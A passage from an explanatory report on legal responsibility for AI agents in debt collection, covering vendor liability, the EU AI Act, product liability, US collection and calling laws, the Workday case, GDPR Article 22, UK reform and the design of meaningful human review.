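One flaw was in the AI call centre, whose web page contained a secret key in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Anyone who copied the key could access the data behind the login screen, including 315,000 recorded calls with customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance, and the AI's suggested next step for each borrower. WIRED reported that an intruder could also have managed the agents and run calling campaigns with them. The other flaw was in the main collections platform, which accepted whatever username the browser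 sent and never checked the token proving that the user had logged in. This exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity documents and full credit reports.

Zveare reported the flaws through India's national computer emergency team on 30 May 2026. Credit Nirvana fixed both on 2 June, which Zveare says was the day the company learned of them. David found no report that anyone else had used them.

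A lender that reviewed its calls and complaints every day would have found no sign of either flaw. It could have hired a security specialist to test the vendor's system, since Zveare was able to do so from outside, but a small lender would rarely think of this and would normally need the vendor's permission. Credit Nirvana could fix the flaws within a day because it controlled the code.

Vendors of hiring software have had similar failures. Krebs on Security (2025) described how a weak password at Paradox.ai exposed 64 million records from a chatbot that many McDonald's franchisees use to screen job applicants. A franchisee had little chance of discovering that password, just as a small collection agency would have had little chance of finding Credit Nirvana's key. Security failures are the easiest cases for holding vendors responsible because the client contributes nothing to them. Responsibility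 for a bad collection call is harder to assign, since the call often combines the vendor's design with the client's data and settings.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, already splits duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. For an AI collections agent, the vendor is normally the provider and the lender or agency is the deployer. A firm that builds its own agent, as Nutun did with Zoey, would be both.

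Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The provider of such a system must assess its risks, test it, document how it works, make it keep logs, write instructions that explain its limits, and design it so that people can oversee it. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor its performance, correct faults and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversight, check that its input data are relevant, and keep the logs for at least six months. If the deployer finds a risk, it must tell the provider. That duty would help with the problem of the 34 banks, because the vendor would receive warnings that each bank might otherwise keep to itself.

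The journalist Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists the three ways a deployer can become a provider: putting its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A bank that bought a general customer service agent and used it to assess loan applicants would therefore take on the provider's duties. The original vendor would still have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

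Model developers have separate, lighter duties, which began in August 2025. They must document their general-purpose models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. The Act does not require them to check how a debt collector uses the resulting product.

### Whether a collections agent is high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness and establishing their credit scores, but not debt collection. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to read the list, which the Irish law firm William Fry summarises in *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. Under the draft, a credit scoring model is high-risk whether the lender built it or bought it. Classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A system with several functions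 is high-risk if any one of them is, but a separate system may use a credit score without becoming high-risk.

On that reading, an agent that reminds people of payments and agrees plans within a creditor's limits is probably not high-risk. An agent that opens credit accounts probably is, if it also assesses whether applicants can repay. Nutun's prediction of how likely each customer is to pay, and how much they can afford, falls between these cases. It helps decide whom to call and what to offer, not who gets a loan, but predicting whether somebody will repay is close to what assessing creditworthiness ordinarily means. A vendor that sold scoring and calling as one product would take a bigger legal risk than one that sold them separately.

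A voice agent could also be high-risk if it detected distress from a customer's tone, even if its purpose was to pass vulnerable customers to staff. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, and the Act defines this as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice. An agent that relied only on the customer's words probably would not be high-risk for this reason.

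Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for listed systems that are unlikely to do serious harm, such as those with little influence on the final decision. The exception would be of little use to a vendor whose software scores individual debtors, because it never covers systems that profile people. The guidelines can't settle doubtful cases, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026).

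### Which duties apply now

Even vendors of high-risk agents have another year to prepare. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

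Two other rules already affect collections vendors. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. One of them requires the provider to design an agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The vendor must therefore build in the disclosure, even if the lender writes the rest of the script. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers both providers and deployers, so it could apply to a vendor that tuned its agent to press people in serious financial difficulty.

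Regulators can fine companies that break these rules. The Act gives customers no right to compensation, which they have to seek under other laws.

### The new Product Liability Directive

One of those laws is about to change, as the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component is liable too, so a claim could reach a model developer as well as a vendor. Software manufacturers also remain liable for defects they introduce in later updates.

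The directive makes some claims easier to prove. If a claimant shows a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. These rules would greatly help someone like Ben, who had no means of examining Eve.

But the directive would probably not help Ben recover $266 paid twice. It covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. Most errors in collections and customer service, such as a wrong balance, an unaffordable plan or a refused refund, cause these kinds of harm. A customer whose doctor diagnosed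 an anxiety disorder after months of wrongful calls might have a claim, and could then add lost earnings. Someone who lost only money would have to rely on consumer, contract or data protection law.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims against AI providers easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 likewise limits product liability to death, injury and damage to private property.

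### When a US vendor is itself a debt collector

US collection law can apply directly to vendors. The FDCPA's definition of a debt collector includes a business that regularly collects, or tries to collect, debts owed to others, "directly or indirectly". Altur appears to meet this definition when it takes on overdue consumer accounts itself. It might not when it rents out its agent by the minute, because it could then argue that the client is the collector and Altur only supplies the tool.

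*Romine v. Diversified Collection Services*, a 1998 federal appeals case, suggests that this defence has limits. Western Union had sold collectors a service that prompted debtors to phone in for a telegram and passed their phone numbers to the collector. The court held that Western Union could be a debt collector because its service went beyond delivering messages. Courts have generally not treated companies that only print and post collectors' letters as debt collectors. An AI agent that identifies the debtor, asks for money and negotiates a plan does far more than either service, so it would be odd to exempt its vendor if Western Union could be covered. However, the higher courts have yet to decide the point for AI vendors.

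Coverage also depends on timing, because the FDCPA generally excludes companies handling debts that were not in default when they took them on. A vendor whose agent calls a bank's customers two days after a missed payment may therefore fall outside the law, while a vendor that receives the same accounts six months later may be covered.

The federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices covers a vendor that helps design or operate a consumer financial service, such as consumer loan collection, even if the vendor is not a debt collector. The CFPB can enforce the ban against the vendor, but consumers cannot sue under it.

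### When a US vendor makes the call

A separate law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, restricts the use of artificial or prerecorded voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, confirmed in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. Borrowers have usually consented by giving the lender their number, but that consent doesn't cover a stranger who later acquires the number.

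The law applies to whoever "makes" the call, which the FCC takes to mean the company that takes the steps needed to place it, or one so involved in placing it that it should count as the caller. Applying this test to messaging apps in 2015, the FCC held that an app was not the sender if users chose to send the invitations, but that another app was the sender because it automatically invited people from its users' contact lists.

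A collections vendor has a stronger defense if its client picks the accounts, the timing and the message, as in the arrangement Zowie describes. If the vendor's own software decides whom to call and when, the vendor starts to resemble the second app. Courts may rule differently on this, because the Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of this law. A lender can also be liable for a vendor's calls under ordinary agency law, and the person called may have claims against both.

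### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of vendor responsibility in the United States is a hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination.

Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims that Workday's software had a discriminatory effect proceed. She reasoned that employers had plausibly delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, because its software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants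 and rejecting others. She said the maker of a spreadsheet, by contrast, would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out older applicants.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this reasoning against the objection that employers can hardly be said to control Workday when they cannot inspect its software. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch features off, audit the results, override decisions or end the contract. Chang would decide whether a vendor is an agent by how much its software influences hiring decisions. On this test, a vendor would be an agent if its software rejects applicants by itself, or if recruiters have the final say but almost always follow the software's recommendation. A vendor that supplies a searchable database would not be.

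In collections, this test would cover a vendor whose agent settles payment plans without a human collector on the call, but probably not one that supplies call recordings or a dialling tool. Chang also excludes developers who release a model for others to run themselves, since nobody has delegated a decision to them.

However, the theory does not apply directly to debt collection. Lin relied on the words "any agent" in discrimination law, but the FDCPA defines a debt collector differently, so a collections plaintiff would have to argue from "directly or indirectly" instead. Mobley might be more useful to someone refused credit, because US law also bans discrimination in lending, but that law is worded differently too.

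No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants over forty join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In mid-2026 she largely rejected another attempt to dismiss the case (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and she will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*).

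A collections vendor could borrow Workday's arguments. Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the disputed decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its products, and each chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, many applicants may be blaming the software for decisions it had no part in.

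### New state laws and a federal bill

American legislators have begun to address vendors, though mostly outside debt collection. In 2025, California's civil rights regulator adopted employment rules that define an employer's "agent" to include those who use automated decision systems to perform the employer's traditional functions. Chang notes that this closely follows Lin's reasoning.

A broader California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. This covers vendors and model developers as well as deploying firms. But the law creates no new duty, and a vendor can still argue that it wasn't careless or that somebody else was at fault. Texas has prohibited companies since January 2026 from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but that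 ban doesn't cover a vendor whose agent simply makes mistakes.

Connecticut has put more pressure on companies that deploy AI. Its SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would put much more responsibility on vendors by letting people bring product liability claims against AI developers for defective design or failure to warn.

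### Should a vendor answer for its clients' mistakes?

Vendors can reasonably object that they do not control what their clients do. If the landlord never reported Ben's settlement, even a perfectly designed Eve would have called about $266 that he did not owe. Vendors also do not usually choose how many times a week to call or which customers to pursue. A vendor that had to answer for those choices would need to inspect its clients' records and veto their campaigns. Few clients would accept this, and many privacy rules would discourage it.

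Supporters of shared responsibility can accept most of this by tying each company's duties to what it controls. The deploying firm would answer for an outdated balance, and the vendor for an agent that ignores a customer who disputes it. Responsibility for settings is less clear, because the vendor decides which ones to offer. If ProCollect turned off transfers to staff, that was its decision, but a vendor that lets clients turn them off completely has also made a design decision. Good logs would help establish which company made each choice.

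Another objection is that sharing duties lets everyone escape responsibility. The agency blames the vendor, the vendor blames the agency's data, and the customer gives up. Workday's defence shows how this might happen. The company says that employers made the decisions, while a rejected applicant may not know whether a person or a program was responsible. Under the simpler rule the CMA favours, Ben would at least know whom to pursue.

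Joint liability can avoid this problem. The customer can claim the full loss from any company that is liable, and that company can then recover the others' shares from them. European data protection law already works this way, for distress as well as financial loss. Under that law, a company that processes data on another's behalf is liable if it breaks its own legal duties or its client's lawful instructions. A vendor like Credit Nirvana could therefore face claims because it has its own duty to keep data secure, but it would not have to pay for a balance that a lender had entered wrongly.

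Unlimited joint liability would be unfair to careful vendors. Suppose an agency loads thousands of settled debts and then goes bankrupt. If the vendor had to pay simply because its agent made the calls, it would in effect insure its least careful clients and charge the careful ones for it. Requiring a breach by the vendor avoids this, but the customer may recover nothing if the agency is bankrupt and the vendor did nothing wrong.

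Vendors also warn that liability would raise prices or put them out of business. Chang answers that staffing agencies and recruiters have survived decades of agency liability, and that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a staffing agency's mistakes rarely occur at dozens of clients on the same day. And if vendors used indemnities to pass every loss back to small agencies, a customer could still sue the vendor, but the vendor would have little more reason to fix its agent than before.

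The case for holding model developers responsible is weaker than the case for holding vendors responsible. A developer may supply the same model to thousands of businesses and know nothing about the script, the account or the customer. The vendor can also test the model in collection calls before using it. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible for what it alone knows or controls, such as a serious defect it concealed or a change it made to the model without telling the vendor. A vendor that was told about a change but released the new version without retesting its agent would have a hard time blaming the developer.

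## The case for requiring a person to review or take over

A bad decision affects the customer until somebody changes it, however the companies divide the cost. Ben first needed someone to check whether he had settled the dispute. A third approach to responsibility therefore relies on the deploying firm's staff, who would either approve the agent's decisions before they take effect or take over when a customer objects.

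A person may notice trouble that nobody planned for. Suppose a woman tells the AI agent she can't talk because "he'll be back soon". The agent might book another call for that evening. An experienced collector might suspect that she is afraid of her partner and ask whether there is a safe way to reach her. A good language model may pick up the same hint, but it can respond only with the actions the firm has given it, and those may not include arranging a safe way to reach her.

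A person can also make exceptions to the policy. If the minimum payment is £50 a month and a customer who starts a new job in three weeks offers £20 until then, a collector with some discretion can accept. But two collectors with discretion may treat similar customers differently, sometimes out of prejudice, whereas an agent should at least apply the £50 rule to everyone.

Customers who think a decision is wrong also need someone who can hear their side, look at the evidence and change the result. Sympathy alone is not enough. In Moffatt's case, an Air Canada employee admitted the chatbot's mistake, but the airline did not reverse its refusal.

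However, staff can only help with the cases that reach them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases. A system may be unable to detect that a case is beyond it. If an AI agent mistakes a dispute for a refusal to pay, nothing would prompt it to transfer the call, so a customer who asks for a person should get one regardless of how the agent has classified the call.

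### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

EU law has required human involvement in some decisions since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

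The leading case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit reference agency. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ sued it. A court in Wiesbaden then referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

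In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had not made. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm has to comply even if no customer invokes it.

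The ruling could cover a vendor that scores debtors. If its software rates a customer as unlikely to keep up a payment plan, and the lender's staff refuse a plan to almost everyone with that rating, the vendor may count as having made the decision. Chang made a similar argument about hiring software when recruiters nearly always follow its recommendations. But frequent agreement alone does little to show that the software made the decision, since staff would also often agree with a system that was usually right.

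Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for a person to explain a lender's credit assessment and review the decision. This applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even alongside human work. This newer right is easier to use because the applicant does not have to prove that the employee who signed the refusal contributed nothing.

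The United States has no general equivalent. A lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, but federal law does not require a person to reconsider the decision. California rules due to apply from 1 January 2027 will let people opt out of some significant automated decisions unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Those rules exempt much of the data that lenders hold, because a federal privacy law already covers it.

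### The UK's 2025 reform

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* later replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Section 80 has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new rules do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, as describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

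A UK firm can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three old exceptions, but it must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the firm up to a month to act on a request, or three months if the request is complex, which is a long time for someone whose bank account the firm has frozen.

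Two prohibitions remain, and both could affect AI agents. One concerns sensitive data, including health data. Suppose a customer tells the agent she has cancer and asks to pay less. If the agent considers her illness and refuses, the decision rests partly on health data. The firm could automate that decision only if she had explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if the decision met a condition of substantial public interest and was either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A firm might try to avoid the rule by having the agent ignore her illness, but that would be worse for her and hard to reconcile with the Consumer Duty. Sending her case to a person lets the firm consider her illness without breaching the prohibition.

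The other prohibition applies when a firm relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes, including crime prevention, for which it can use personal data without weighing the effect on the person. A lender that relied on this basis to screen applicants for fraud could not let an automated system refuse them by itself.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the reform removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data is concerned. For many borrowers the loss is smaller than that suggests, because lenders could already automate decisions that a credit contract required, and borrowers could ask for a human under both the old and new rules. The reform makes more difference to a debt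 buyer choosing whom to sue, which would have struggled under the old rules to show that automating the choice was necessary for any contract.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Both the old and new rules depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that person should assess the decision before the firm applies it, consider the data behind it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They also need enough training to understand how the system works and where it fails. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

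Spot checks do not count either, because no person looks at the decisions left out of the sample. An employee who listens to some of Zoey's calls may find serious faults, but every payment plan Zoey agrees to is still a solely automated decision.

These rules give firms an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little. Once a person is meaningfully involved, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the customer loses the safeguards in Article 22C. A firm may sincerely believe that its reviewer is meaningfully involved when the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen. The ICO found this in recruitment. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), many employers with automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and several did not realise it or did not admit it. Reed Smith says that much of the human review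 organisations claimed to have was inconsistent or superficial. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, and suggests that firms should treat a system as if it were acting alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

The ICO's guidance could still change. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists planned publications, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter expect a statutory code in 2027, which courts would have to take into account. Ministers can also make regulations defining meaningful human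 involvement, so the test could become looser or stricter without a new Act.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act addresses oversight through the design of the system and the choice of staff. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises the two main provisions. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and detect anomalies. The design must also allow them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too easily, and to disregard or override an output and stop the system.

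Article 26 requires the deploying firm to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A new employee who needs a supervisor's permission to reverse a refusal probably lacks that authority.

Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. A lender could comply with a human on the loop if that suited the risk, although the GDPR might require more for a particular refusal of credit. These duties begin in December 2027 and will matter more for agents that assess credit applicants than for those that only collect debts.

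### Five decisions

Applying the legal tests to ordinary decisions shows how few of an agent's actions need individual approval.

| Decision | Legal or similarly significant effect? | When a person should be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an account | Yes for credit and usually for banking; rarely for a shop account | Before a refusal over identity or suspected fraud; otherwise on request |
| Refusing a payment plan | Often | Before the refusal becomes final |
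| Taking a debt to court | Yes | Before every claim |
| Choosing when to call | Rarely | When setting the schedule |
| Sending a reactivation offer | Rarely for a discount; possibly for credit or an old debt | When approving the campaign |

The ICO gives automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision. Requiring a person to approve every refusal would slow lending considerably, and an applicant who gets a clear reason, such as a missed payment last year, can dispute it. Human review is more useful when the refusal is based on an identity or fraud check, because an applicant whom the system has confused with someone with the same name may not know what to contest. A person who briefly checked the documents before the refusal could catch the mistake.

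Refusing a payment plan is harder to classify. The ICO says that a decision involves some evaluation of personal data, beyond applying a rule that a person has already set. If a manager sets the minimum at £50 a month and the agent turns down an offer of £40, the lender could argue that the manager made the decision. If the agent examines the customer's income and spending and concludes that she can afford £50, the agent has made the decision. The safeguards are meant to protect customers, but they may therefore not apply to a fixed minimum, which is stricter and ignores the customer's circumstances.

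Refusing a customer's repayment offer can lead to fees, a default on her credit record or court action, so the effect will often be significant. If a firm cannot reliably tell which customers a decision will affect seriously, the ICO tells it to apply the safeguards to everyone. A sensible arrangement would let the agent accept offers but pass proposed refusals to staff, much like the lending process that PYMNTS described. Accepting an offer can also do harm if a frightened customer promises more than she can pay, so the agent should refer offers that look unaffordable too.

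Court action is the clearest case for requiring a person's approval first. In England and Wales, a claimant can usually win by default if the defendant doesn't respond within 14 days of receiving the claim, and the judgment stays on a public register for six years unless the defendant pays within a month. A person whose claim form went to an old address may learn of the judgment only when another lender turns them down. Someone already has to sign a statement that the facts in the claim are true, and risks proceedings for contempt of court if they sign without honestly believing it. That person could check the balance, the address and any earlier dispute before signing.

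A signature alone does little to guarantee that a person has reviewed a claim, though. In 2014 the CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia debt collection law firm, alleging that one lawyer had signed more than 130,000 claims in two years, or about one every two minutes of each working day. The firm later settled for $3.1 million. A company that automates its court claims should not be able to meet a human review requirement by having someone sign them at that rate.

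Most people don't much mind whether a call comes at ten in the morning or four in the afternoon, and nobody could usefully approve each of Zoey's 90,000 call attempts in a day. People should set the permitted hours and the maximum number of calls, review complaints, and make sure the software obeys customers who say a time is unsafe or inconvenient.

A discount offer to a lapsed customer resembles the video recommendations that the ICO considers unlikely to have a significant effect. The customer can also stop the marketing, because UK and EU law give people an absolute right to object to it. But an invitation to borrow more could greatly affect someone already struggling with debt, and so could a request for a small payment on a dormant debt if paying would restart the period in which the creditor can sue. A person should check the limitation dates and decide who belongs in such a campaign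 before the agent contacts anyone, because an error in either step affects every message.

### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a person to review or take over may simply provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish developed this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even with little control over what it did. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest employee.

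One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Many accounts blamed the operators, although the control room's designers had given them misleading information. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Years of reliable automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand.

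The criminal case over an Uber test car shows how far blame can shift from a company to the person monitoring its system. In 2018, the car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber shared the fault because it had designed a job that required a person to stay alert for hours while nothing went wrong.

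A collections reviewer could end up in a similar position. The reviewer might approve cases of refused payment plans from a screen that shows two lines of the agent's summary and a green button. In one case, the customer had told the agent he was thinking of killing himself, but the summary reads "declined offer". When this comes to light, the firm can show its regulator the reviewer's name beside the approval and say it has dismissed the person responsible.

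Live handovers carry the same risk. An AI agent might argue with a customer for ten minutes and then transfer the call to a collector, who has to deal with the customer's anger and may know only what the agent recorded. If the firm also used the agent to score its collectors' calls, as Nutun does, the agent could mark down a collector for a bad conversation that the agent had caused.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

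Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, took the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued, largely from studies of whether reviewers catch errors, that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not get an unreliable algorithm approved on its own may get it approved by promising that an official will have the final say. Responsibility then moves from the people who chose the algorithm to the official who has to work with it.

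Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green would then let the public review that justification. Green wrote about governments, but a lender could also use a reviewer to excuse a flawed agent. If the agent often misses signs of illness, promising that staff will read the transcripts does not make it fit to negotiate with people who are ill. DLA Piper also warn against making oversight a permanent workaround for an unsuitable system.

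This is a strong objection to relying on staff to find errors unprompted. It is a weaker objection to giving customers access to a person, because then the customer identifies the problem. Ben knew that he did not owe the money, so an employee only had to look it up. Appeals don't help people who don't know that something has gone wrong or who give up too soon, so some decisions still need a check before they take effect.

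Financial officials also have doubts, but more about scale. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants had told the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain as AI agents moved into core processes. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that in May executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned the human in the loop as a governance tool. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

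Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, made a similar point in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be necessary. She was discussing trading and payments, where agents may act too quickly for anyone to approve each step, whereas a lender has weeks to decide whether to sue somebody. These doubts rule out having a person approve every action, but a person could still approve the few that are hard to reverse.

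Making a senior manager accountable overall gives a regulator someone to question, but it does not help a customer on the phone who needs somebody to correct a balance today.

### What a reviewer could fairly answer for

Supporters of human review can accept much of Elish's and Green's criticism and reply that it describes badly designed jobs. DLA Piper says a reviewer needs, among other things, authority, competence, independence, time and information. A firm should also protect reviewers from unfair blame, because a reviewer who fears punishment for disagreeing with the agent will usually agree with it.

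Authority means the reviewer can reverse a decision without asking permission, and can have the agent paused if the same fault keeps appearing. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to override a system in case it turns out to be right. DLA Piper adds that disagreeing often takes more justification than agreeing. A firm could remove that imbalance by requiring a short reason either way, or by asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

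Review time depends on the decision, but a manager can estimate it. If an agent speaks to 3,000 customers a day and proposes to refuse payment plans to 5% of them, staff have 150 cases to review each day. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, or enough for about four people. A firm that assigns only one person is choosing to leave most of those cases without a proper review, even if its policy requires one.

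A reviewer needs more than the agent's own summary, because one who reads nothing else will repeat any mistake in it. The ICO's draft guidance on human intervention says that reviewers should have all the relevant data and original facts, and consider anything the customer adds. In collections, the data would include the recording, the payment history and notes of earlier disputes.

EU aviation law offers a model for protecting staff. Under its "just culture" principle, front-line workers are not punished for actions or omissions in keeping with their training and experience, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate violations. This is meant to encourage people to report mistakes so that others can learn from them. A collections reviewer who realises days later that some approvals were wrong should likewise be able to say so without losing a bonus, since the firm may still have time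 to stop the letters.

In the UK, the FCA's conduct rules already apply personally to most employees of the firms it regulates, including those who review calls, and require them to act with due skill, care and diligence. But an employee breaches the rules only if they are personally culpable, meaning they acted deliberately or fell below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances. If a reviewer had a quota of one case every forty seconds, that should count as one of the circumstances.

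Under good conditions, a reviewer could fairly answer for their own work. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes and the recording, hears the customer say he has paid, and approves the court claim without checking. The reviewer should have to explain that decision and might reasonably face discipline. The same goes for someone who approves cases without opening them, falsifies a record, or notices a repeated fault and tells nobody. The firm should still compensate the customer, as it does when other employees make mistakes.

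The reviewer should not be held accountable for calls they never saw, errors that the available evidence could not reveal, or the agent's design. If the manager gave the reviewer only forty seconds and a summary, the manager should be held accountable for the approval, even though the reviewer's name is on it.

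## How regulated firms oversee their agents

How a firm organises its oversight determines how much time and information a reviewer gets. Large financial firms usually divide the work into three "lines of defence". The collections or customer service team runs the AI agent and is responsible for the results. A separate risk and compliance team sets limits and checks that the first team keeps to them. Internal auditors examine both teams and report to the board. A small collection agency may have one compliance officer and no auditors.

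Firms seldom publish details of how they oversee their agents, so most of the evidence is what executives and vendors choose to say in public. Nutun, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Swedish bank Klarna, and EXL, a New York company that sells AI collections agents, have each described parts of the process.

### Before launch

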